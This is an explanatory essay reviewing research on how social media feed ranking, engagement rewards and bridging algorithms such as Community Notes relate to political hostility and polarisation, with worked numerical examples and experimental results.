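Changing one reader's feed has the same effect on that reader as changing everyone's only if changes to other people's feeds make no difference to them. That is unlikely on a platform where readers also write the posts. The effect of changing every feed could be larger or smaller. If a new ranking stops insults from spreading, authors might calm down, or they might find subtler insults that the ranking fails to catch.

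Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X has the same limit. So does a newer study from the collaboration with Meta, which found that removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds didn't measurably change their beliefs. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that technology companies may use that result to clear themselves of blame.

### Authors learn what gets rewarded

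Ranking affects how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who see any post by a certain author like it. If the platform shows her calm posts to 1,000 people and her outraged ones to 2,000, the calm posts get 20 likes and the outraged ones get 40. She may conclude that people prefer her outraged posts, although viewers like both kinds at the same rate.

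Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether such rewards change what people write. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied the software to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines removing a passenger from a flight.

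When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The researchers controlled for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

The effect was weaker among people with a longer history on Twitter. They may already have learnt what their followers reward, in which case the daily figure understates how much they have changed since joining. The weaker effect also suggests that the learning levels off, so multiplying 2 per cent by hundreds of days would greatly exaggerate the total change.

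These data can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Half the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. All participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received.

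In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as they went on. In the second, the group that had seen only neutral tweets got more likes for neutral ones and learnt to choose those. People might therefore learn to write calm posts on a platform that rewarded them. But participants were told to work out what their network liked, and they had an incentive to collect likes. The experiments show that people can learn this way, but not how much they do so on their own accounts. Outrage is also different from hostility to a political party, since people can be outraged at an airline, for example.

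Which reactions authors can see may matter too. Suppose a moderate post would get 30 likes and 5 dislikes, and an extreme one 40 likes and 60 dislikes. An author who sees only the likes will think the extreme post did better. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) reports simulations in which people generally express more extreme opinions when the platform doesn't show counts of negative reactions. This seems to conflict with the experience of the Reddit communities whose discussions improved after they hid the downvote button, although hiding a button is different from hiding a count.

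In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that this kind of learning gradually changes the supply of messages for everyone, because ranking rewards some messages and authors notice what spreads. Clementson calls this a "selection environment" and argues that it can do serious harm even if ranked feeds have little short-term effect on their readers.

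The mix of posts could change even if no author learnt to write differently. Imagine 90 calm authors and 10 angry ones who all post equally often. If 5 per cent of the calm authors lose interest each month because nobody reacts to them, while all the angry ones stay, about 49 calm authors remain after a year and the angry authors' share of posts rises from 10 to 17 per cent. This is plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that commenters who got no votes were the most likely to leave.

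If Clementson is right, ranking influences even a chronological feed, and nobody knows how hostile Twitter's chronological feed would have been if Twitter had never ranked posts. But Clementson's article is a commentary that proposes an explanation to test and reports no new measurements. The best evidence from a real platform may still be what political parties told Facebook after its 2018 change, although the parties had their own reasons to blame the company.

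### A few loud users

In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, Lloyd (2026) reports that the psychologist Jay Van Bavel compares social media to a funhouse mirror that distorts society's reflection. One source of distortion is how unequally people post. *The Role of Social Media in Polarizing Canadians* (Bridgman, 2023) found that about 10 per cent of people produced roughly 80 per cent of the tweets about Canadian politics during the 2019 federal election, on average 36 times as many per person as the rest. This 10 per cent also had stronger political convictions and much higher affective polarisation than the average Canadian.

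If half of this active tenth's posts are hostile, compared with one in twenty of everyone else's, then 41 per cent of all posts are hostile. If everyone posted equally often, the figure would be 9.5 per cent. A reader who treats the feed as a sample of public opinion will therefore think hostility is about four times as common among users as it is. A chronological feed would have the same distortion, so an experiment that compares it with a ranked feed can detect only what the ranking adds.

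Readers also misjudge individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they were when they wrote a tweet, then asked others to judge the writer's outrage from the text. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. The researchers argue that this leads people to overestimate how hostile groups are to each other.

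An experiment on individual readers could detect some of this by asking participants what they think their opponents are like. But it would miss the effect on people who get their impression of the public second-hand, from journalists or relatives who use the platform.

Bridgman argues that a small polarised minority can change a country's politics even if the average person's attitudes stay the same. Just over 100,000 people, less than 1 per cent of eligible voters, took part in the 2013 Liberal leadership race, which chose a future prime minister. If a feed made 20,000 such voters more extreme, it could change who won. Bridgman acknowledges that studies have found very active users to be more extreme but haven't established that social media made them so.

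### When calmer readers write calmer posts

People who see less hostility may write less of it, which would give their own readers calmer feeds in turn. Let r be the number of hostile posts that disappear from other people's feeds, because readers no longer write them, for each one that a new ranking hides. If the same thing happens at every step, the total reduction is:

total reduction = posts hidden by the ranking ÷ (1 − r)

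If the ranking hides 10 posts, the total reduction is 12.5 posts when r is 0.2, 20 when r is 0.5, and 50 when r is 0.8. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only the effect of the first 10.

No study has measured r on a real platform. In Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues' first experiment, people who had just seen the mostly outraged feed chose an outraged tweet first by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed chose a neutral one by about 1.7 to 1. Raising the share of outraged tweets in the feed by 75 percentage points therefore raised the share of people who chose one first by roughly 46 points, which would make r about 0.6. That estimate is probably far too high for ordinary use, because participants were trying to please an unfamiliar network.

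Unequal posting lowers r further. If a tenth of users write four fifths of the political posts, calming the average reader removes very little hostility from anyone else's feed. The effect on other people's feeds depends largely on whether the most active users respond, and they may be hard to influence. In the Twitter data, people in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage and changed less in response to likes.

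### How much is there to explain?

In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who spend more time online. One might expect the opposite if feeds were driving Americans apart. The finding holds for an index of eight measures of polarisation and for all but one of the measures individually. The comparison runs from 1996 to 2016 (Brown University, 2017). An earlier version, *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017), used nine measures and reached the same conclusion.

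This is a problem for the internet theory. Suppose going online raised a person's polarisation by 10 points and had no effect on anyone else. If 90 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people were online, average polarisation would rise by 9 points in the younger group and 4 in the older group. For the older group's polarisation to rise more, as observed, something other than the internet would have to raise it by over 5 points more than it raised the younger group's.

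But the internet could also affect older people who aren't online. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists consider whether polarised young people might influence their elders directly, or push politicians and news outlets towards more extreme positions. They conclude that such spillovers would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause of rising polarisation. The spillovers would also have to affect older people more, because if they affected everyone equally, polarisation would still rise more among the young.

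The study is strong evidence that the internet was not the main driver of polarisation up to 2016. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because it measures exposure by use of the internet and social media in general, and its data end two years before Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares.

Other countries adopted the same technology, but their politics developed differently. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys of affective polarisation from twelve wealthy democracies. The table shows the average change per decade in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties, on a 100-point scale.

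| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
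| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Affective polarisation fell in six of the twelve countries (first column), which people often cite against the idea that social media polarises everyone. But the other two columns show that the trend was worse after 2000 than before in every country except Switzerland. This would be expected if something new and widespread had begun to push people apart, although many of the estimates rest on only three to five surveys. The United States is the only country where the rise after 2000 is clearly distinguishable from zero.

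Countries where internet use grew faster did not polarise faster. With only twelve countries, all of which went online at about the same time, this comparison could easily miss a real effect. Faster polarisation was most strongly associated with polarisation among politicians. This apparent rival explanation may not be entirely separate from the effect of the internet, because politicians could be among the authors who learn from likes to express outrage.

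The American figures also limit how much ranking can explain. If the trend from before 2000 had continued, the gap would have grown by about 6 points between 2000 and 2020. At the faster rate after 2000, it grew by about 19. The extra 13 points have to cover everything that changed after 2000, including cable news, wars and a financial crisis. By the rough calculation from Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, switching one reader from a chronological to a ranked feed cools feelings towards the other party by about half a degree. For ranking to explain even half of the 13 points, hidden effects would have to multiply that figure by 13, which means r in the formula above would have to be 0.92 and hostility would almost sustain itself. A much smaller multiplier would be enough if the effects on individuals build up over years, which no experiment has tested.

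By contrast, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* lists causal studies from established democracies in which social media and internet use increased polarisation. Taken together, the evidence suggests that digital media is more likely to be one of several contributors to polarisation than to be the main cause or irrelevant.

### Paying people to leave

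If a ranked feed harms its readers, leaving the platform should help them. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Most of the first group complied, with 15 to 20 per cent using the platform on a typical day in the last five weeks, compared with nearly 90 per cent of the second group.

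Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030. Neither effect was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. They cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the Facebook effect equals about a year and a half of growth. The confidence interval for that effect runs from zero to twice its size. Opinions on issues did not measurably change, nor did people's perception of how polarised the country was.

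An earlier Facebook experiment with 2,897 people, before the 2018 midterm elections, found a statistically significant fall of 0.10 standard deviations in polarisation on issues. It also estimated a fall of 0.06 standard deviations in affective polarisation, but that could have been chance. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people encounter politics everywhere during a presidential election, which may outweigh the effect of a single platform. The two experiments also asked about different issues.

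Their data support the first explanation. People who left Facebook reported getting political information about 25 times a week instead of 26. They also spent some of the time they saved on other social apps, and they still lived in a country where other people were using Facebook.

Those who left also wrote fewer political posts, so their friends' feeds contained a little less politics. The survey couldn't measure any effect on these friends, because most of them weren't in the study. Allcott and colleagues warn that many people leaving, or the platform closing, could change how people get information and what news outlets cover. Economists call these general equilibrium effects, meaning effects that appear once everyone has adjusted to a change.

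Deactivation also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because it removes everything else on the platform too. The people who left Facebook, for example, knew less about recent news. If some of what they lost had been making them less hostile, the experiment would understate the harm done by the rest.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that engagement-maximising algorithms are the main reason people hold such opposed beliefs online. They ask what would have happened if platforms had not adopted these algorithms after about 2012, and Farrell sets out their answer in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024).

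Their model assumes that people look for evidence to support what they already want to believe. A person who thinks an election was stolen searches for proof, finds a page and links to it on social media. An old-fashioned search engine treats links as a sign of quality, so the page becomes easier to find, and more people link to it. In the model, this loop produces a few enormous communities with shared beliefs and many tiny ones. Before the internet, people with odd beliefs had trouble finding one another, and their errors varied so much that they partly cancelled out.

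Nate Matias, a researcher who favours studying platforms together with the communities that use them, objected strongly, although he too is sceptical of blaming algorithms for polarisation. As Farrell reports it, Matias made four complaints:

- "Toxicity", a word Farrell and Shalizi used, has no agreed meaning.
- They seemed to assume that many small groups would be more toxic than a few large ones.
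- Talk of polarisation and group size can be a way to avoid talking about racism, sexism and inequality.
- The model is too simple and needs more empirical work behind it.

Farrell accepts the first complaint but says the second reverses their argument, since they worry about false beliefs gathering large followings. On inequality, he agrees that the apparent consensus of earlier decades depended partly on excluding Black Americans and others from public debate, and that some conflict comes from efforts to correct this. But he maintains that democracy is in danger if people can't agree on who won an election. He says the model does have an empirical basis, because it builds on psychological research, but concedes that it is severely limited.

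The most serious weakness is that the imagined world without algorithms still has a search engine that ranks pages by links and activity, which is close to ranking by popularity. The model therefore suggests that polarised beliefs could arise without personalised feeds, but not that they could arise without any ranking by engagement. Matias doesn't mention this problem, at least in Farrell's account. One reader of Farrell's post also objected that a creationist who searches for information about evolution will mostly find biology, unless the search terms already favour creationist sites.

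Farrell says explicitly that the model doesn't rule out a contribution from algorithms. Even if polarisation would happen without them, they may speed it up. The model concerns beliefs, so it is also consistent with the finding that hostile posts make people dislike their opponents more.

### Telling a small effect from a hidden one

Critics can reasonably object that an experiment with a null result could not have detected the effect, but they could dismiss every null result this way unless they say what evidence would change their minds. One way to test the objection would be to change the feeds of whole communities. For example, a platform could choose 100 towns at random and hide hostile posts from nobody in a third of them, from half the users in another third, and from everyone in the rest.

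The most informative comparison would be between people in the half-changed towns whose own ranking stayed the same and people in the unchanged towns. If the first group became less hostile than the second, the improvement must have reached them through other people. If they didn't, and people in the fully changed towns improved no more than Piccardi and colleagues' participants did, the effect is probably as small as it appears in experiments on individuals, at least over the length of the experiment.

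Such a study needs many more people, because neighbours share local news and tend to resemble one another. The usual correction divides the sample by:

1 + (people per town − 1) × ρ

ρ (rho) measures how alike people in the same town are, from 0 to 1. With 230 people in each of 100 towns and a ρ of only 0.01, the 23,000 participants would give about as much information as 7,000 independent ones.

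In a second experiment, a platform could randomly choose some authors and show their calm posts to a larger audience for several months, then compare what they write with what other authors write. If the two groups' posts were equally hostile at the end, Clementson's argument would be much weaker. It would gain support if the chosen authors became calmer, especially if they included the very active users who write most of the posts in the feed.

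Changes to a whole platform offer a cheaper but weaker test. When X publishes new weights, as it did in August 2026, researchers can follow people who post on both X and another site. If rewards influence what people write, their posts on X should change over the following months while their posts elsewhere stay much the same. A change on both sites would suggest events in the news caused it, although people might also carry habits from one site to the other.

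None of these designs would fully capture effects that pass through national politicians and the press, because a senator writes for the whole country rather than one town. To detect those effects, a platform would have to change its ranking at different times in different countries, and researchers would have to ask both users and non-users how they feel about their political opponents.

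## Which other ways of ranking reduce hostility?

Switching to a chronological feed removes few hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed far more by moving them lower in the feed. Ranking by what people say they want to see also reduced hostility, but favoured the reader's own side. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree.

The largest system built on this idea is Community Notes, which X uses to correct misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes about a post, other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X displays a note under the post if it scores highly enough. The system doesn't order anyone's feed. Originally, a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large or well-organised faction could get its own notes displayed. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues,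 2022) describes the formula that replaced this rule in February 2022, when X was still called Twitter and Community Notes was called Birdwatch.

### How the formula finds agreement

The software tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

μ (mu) is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for people who approve of nearly everything, so their approval says less about any particular note. The viewpoint numbers can be positive or negative. If the rater and the note are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction. The note term is whatever approval remains after the software has accounted for everything else, and it serves as the note's score. X displays notes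 that score at least 0.40.

As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the software learns raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without being told who is liberal or conservative. It looks for the differences that best explain who approves of what, and gives similar numbers to raters who usually agree with each other and different numbers to those who usually disagree.

Several sets of numbers may predict the ratings almost equally well, so the formula also penalises large numbers. The software looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

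total = squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (μ² + squared rater and note terms) + 0.03 × squared viewpoints

Because the penalty on note terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the software attributes approval to a shared viewpoint whenever it can. Suppose μ is 0.15, all raters are equally lenient, and the software has already placed one side at 1 and the other at −1. If six people from the same side rate a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the note scores 0.14. If the six raters are instead split evenly between the two sides, a shared viewpoint can't explain their approval, and the note scores 0.83.

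Wojcik and colleagues then repeat the calculation without raters whose early ratings matched the first results less than 66 per cent of the time. This and a similar filter for people who write poor notes removed about half of all raters. X has since added more models and checks, but *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) still gives 0.40 as the threshold for displaying a note, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gives the same five-to-one ratio of penalties.

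### A popular attack against a useful summary

The same formula could rank posts in a forum. Suppose that 60 members support rent control and 40 oppose it, and that all 100 vote on two posts. One post is a furious attack on landlords, and the other summarises what rent control did in one city. With μ at 0.15 and the two sides at 1 and −1, as before, the scores are:

| | Attack on landlords | Summary |
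|---|---|---|
| Upvotes from 60 supporters | 57 (95%) | 36 (60%) |
| Upvotes from 40 opponents | 4 (10%) | 24 (60%) |
| Net score | +22 | +20 |
| Post's viewpoint | 0.425 | 0 |
| Bridging score | 0.375 | 0.45 |

The attack ranks first by net score, but the summary ranks first by bridging score. The formula predicts that a supporter will rate the attack 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.425 = 0.95. For an opponent, it subtracts the viewpoint term, which gives 0.15 + 0.375 − 0.425 = 0.10. Both predictions match the actual votes. The table omits the penalties because, with this many votes, they change the bridging scores by less than 0.001.

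In this simplified case, the bridging score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ, so the size of each side doesn't affect it as long as both cast enough votes. If all 100 members voted strictly by side, a post for rent control and a post against it would each score 0.35, whereas their net scores would be +20 and −20. Bridging can therefore remove the amplification that counting votes gives the majority.

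### What happened on Community Notes

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the formula in surveys of the platform's users. People who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by the formula were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw it without a note. For notes chosen by the old 84 per cent rule, the figure was 22 per cent. Democrats and Republicans also found the formula's notes more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans.

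The 41 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers chose the formula from several using the same survey that produced this figure, and the best result in such a comparison is often partly due to chance. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction was 26 per cent. That survey also included some notes that scored too low for X to display, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

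These surveys measured belief in misleading claims, not hostility. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared how 4,367 contributors rated one another's notes in the eight months before the change of formula and the seven months after it. A measure of how cleanly the contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of interactions that were negative rose from 32 to 39 per cent.

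Contributors therefore disagreed more often but less along party lines. Bertani and colleagues suggest that another of the system's rules may explain the rise in negative ratings. New contributors must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they can write notes, and it is easier to spot an obvious flaw in a bad note than to check the sources of a good one. A negative rating is not necessarily hostile, since a person can reject a poorly sourced note without disliking its author.

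The results were similar for people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers alone don't explain them. However, Twitter changed the formula for everyone at once, which makes it hard to rule out other causes, such as news events. The new formula also settled the status of fewer notes than majority voting would have.

### What bridging can bury

If a platform ranked every post by its bridging score, a puppy photo liked by 90 per cent of people on each side would score 0.75 and rank above every political post in the rent-control example. People might argue less simply because they saw less politics. The platform could address this by comparing political posts only with each other, but the blandest could still rank highest.

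Another objection is that the formula measures only one kind of disagreement. Community Notes has no fixed list of sides, but it gives each person a single viewpoint number. Two conservatives may agree on taxes while one trusts public health agencies and the other doesn't. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they have agreed across a real divide, but the formula counts this as agreement between people on the same side.

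Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether this matters by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint numbers per person instead of one. Adding the second number improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. The first number corresponds to political left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also divided people little on the second number, but 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most.

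This doesn't prove that X should have published the rejected notes. They had low note terms even in the model with two viewpoint numbers, so some may just have been less helpful. But a platform that brings left and right together can still neglect people who are divided over something else.

The most serious objection is that the formula uses only ratings, so it can't distinguish an insult from a true claim when both are popular with only one side. If the post attacking landlords had instead accurately corrected a false claim about them and received the same votes, it would still score 0.375, and on Community Notes it would stay hidden.

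Andreou and Sirivianos cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of 13 countries, which found that Community Notes does too little about polarising posts around elections. They also cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that moderation by consensus pushes raters in the minority towards the majority view. The filter that removes raters who often disagree with the results could add to that pressure.

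X publishes only about 11 per cent of notes overall. Published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to earlier research that Bertani and colleagues cite, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours. At that rate, about 95 per cent of reposting is over before the note appears.

Wojcik and colleagues accepted the risk of hiding good notes because they thought publishing bad ones would do more damage to the community and to Twitter's reputation. That is a reasonable choice for a label that seems to carry the platform's authority. In a feed, a low bridging score would only move a post down, so each mistake would matter less, but the formula would affect far more of what people read.

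### Consensus and accuracy

Even when bridging brings people's opinions closer together, they may agree on something false. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) give the example of predicting whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100, where everyone could agree on the wrong answer. They therefore tested bridging alongside an alternative they call intelligence-based ranking, which aims to make people's beliefs more accurate.

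In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. In the second stage, 995 other people stated their beliefs about each topic, read three posts about it, and then stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five rankings:

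- **Random:** any three posts on the topic.
- **Shared engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- **Personalised engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** the posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side skipped without voting.

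Burton and colleagues compared the rankings by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 people who had all seen the same ranking. They measured consensus by how much the spread of beliefs within a group shrank, and accuracy by how close the group's average prediction came to the truth. The table shows how often a group with one ranking did better than a group with another, so 50 per cent means no difference.

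| Compared with | Bridging did better on consensus | Intelligence-based did better on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Shared engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random | 35% | 67% |
| Bridging | – | 57% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement, but less than showing three randomly chosen posts did. Intelligence-based ranking did better than every other method except shared engagement, which led to far more accurate judgements even though its readers found the posts less civil and more emotional. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that intelligence-based ranking made judgements more accurate than engagement-based ranking did, but in these figures that is true only for personalised engagement.

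Ranking by personalised engagement did worst on both consensus and accuracy, but its posts got the highest ratings for insight. Readers rated bridging posts as less insightful than the personalised ones but more insightful than those chosen by shared engagement, which slightly weakens the criticism that bridging is bland.

The experiment's bridging rule was much cruder than the one on Community Notes. It ranked posts by how evenly their upvotes were split between the two sides, not by how many they received, so a post with 12 upvotes from each side would outrank one with 120 from liberals and 100 from conservatives. The results also varied greatly by topic. Everyone assigned to bridging saw the same three posts on each topic, so the consensus result depends on nine posts. A few unusually persuasive ones could have changed it. The study measured what people believed, not how they felt about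 their opponents.

### Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested how five alternative rankings of people's own feeds affect hostility. Stray and colleagues chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 participants used a browser extension that either applied one of the five rankings to their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or left the feeds unchanged.

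Two of the rankings used the word "bridging" in a different sense from Community Notes. They judged posts by their wording rather than by who approved of them. Software from Jigsaw, a Google company that partly funded this part of the experiment, scored each post or comment for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The ranking called Uprank Bridging put the posts with the highest average at the top. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used this formula instead:

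score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering and stereotyping, and toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose an angry comment about rent tells a moving personal story and scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity. A calmer comment scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the angry comment first, by 0.6 to 0.5. If the formula also subtracts the average of the divisive rhetoric and toxicity scores, the calmer comment ranks first, by 0.35 to 0.15.

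Diverse Approval came closest to the idea behind Community Notes, but it didn't use real votes. Instead, a language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Political and social posts in people's feeds were then replaced with others that scored at least 3 for both. This avoided filling feeds with apolitical posts, such as ones about puppies, but the researchers didn't systematically check the model's estimates against real people's opinions.

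The remaining two also changed which posts people saw. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that broke party stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with unaltered feeds. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

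| Ranking | Affective polarisation (standard deviations) | Quality of experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
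| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

All five estimates for polarisation are in the same direction, but only Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had significant individual effects. Both are borderline significant after a strict correction for testing five rankings. The study was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another. The result for Add News fits Levy's finding that subscribing to news outlets from the other side slightly reduced hostility.

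The combined fall of about 0.03 standard deviations is more certain than the 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap, because it uses everyone's answers and the researchers planned that analysis in advance. The margin of error for the thermometer result is also about 1.5 degrees, so it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Roughly half of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. That cooling lowers affective polarisation without reducing hostility. Neither the cooling nor the warming was significant by itself. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

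The rankings had no significant overall effect on most of the other outcomes: well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news either, although its designers had hoped it would.

### Time spent and enjoyment

Companies may reject a calmer ranking if people spend less time on the platform as a result. According to the paper, the five rankings together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. These changes are about 7 to 11 per cent of participants' average use, which was only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, three on X and two on Reddit.

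The combined figures are puzzling, however, because they almost exactly match the paper's separate results for the two Uprank rankings alone, on all three platforms. A simple average of the five rankings' effects on X is only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The reported increase on X may therefore describe the Uprank rankings rather than all five. It is still good evidence that some calmer rankings don't drive people away from X.

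People's experiences became slightly worse overall. The index in the table combines questions about whether participants had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings caused most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about opponents may be unpleasant to read, and notes that the team had done little testing of the rankings with users beforehand.

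Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best results overall. It reduced polarisation and increased time on X, with no significant harm to people's experience, but it reduced time on Facebook and Reddit. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about a sixth and had no clear effect on polarisation. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* that an algorithm that could improve discussion has little value if users leave.

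### Who stayed in the experiment

The researchers showed a screening survey to more than 250,000 people and accepted only those who used Chrome on a computer and did at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing there. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Participants were therefore unusually likely to browse social media on a computer and unusually willing to keep taking part in a study. Sixty-two per cent were Democrats or leaned that way.

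With this much dropout, it is hard to know how well the results apply to other people. The comparison between rankings may still be fair, because people with altered feeds completed the later surveys at almost the same rate as those with normal feeds. But different kinds of people may have left each group. If the people most annoyed by Add News dropped out, for example, the results from those who remained would make it look more successful than it was.

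Participants also had only about three to four months with the new feeds before the last survey, rather than six, because some rankings started in early September and others in October. The researchers also used answers from a survey just before the election, when three of the rankings had been running on Facebook for only a week or two.

It's unclear whether the rankings reduced polarisation on all three platforms. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Including people who used X for up to five minutes a week brought the fall back to 0.027. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect depends on X, but the experiment provides little separate evidence of an effect on Facebook or Reddit.

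### Would it work better across a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment understates what a platform could achieve, partly because it didn't change what people saw on their phones. If the effect is proportional to the share of browsing that changes, a full change would double it for someone who does half their scrolling on a phone, from a fall of 1.5 degrees to 3. The increase could be smaller if the first few hostile posts a person sees cause most of the harm.

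The researchers also expect that readers, politicians and journalists would write less divisive posts if everyone's feed changed. But people could game the new ranking instead. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that measure when they found that it mostly picked out long comments. If a platform had used it for everyone, people could have moved insulting comments up the feed by making them longer.

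Another experiment offers a little evidence against a large effect on what readers write. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third favoured constructive dialogue and moved down toxic posts and posts by people who posted extremely often.

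Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. It had no significant effect on what they posted, liked or shared, though eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

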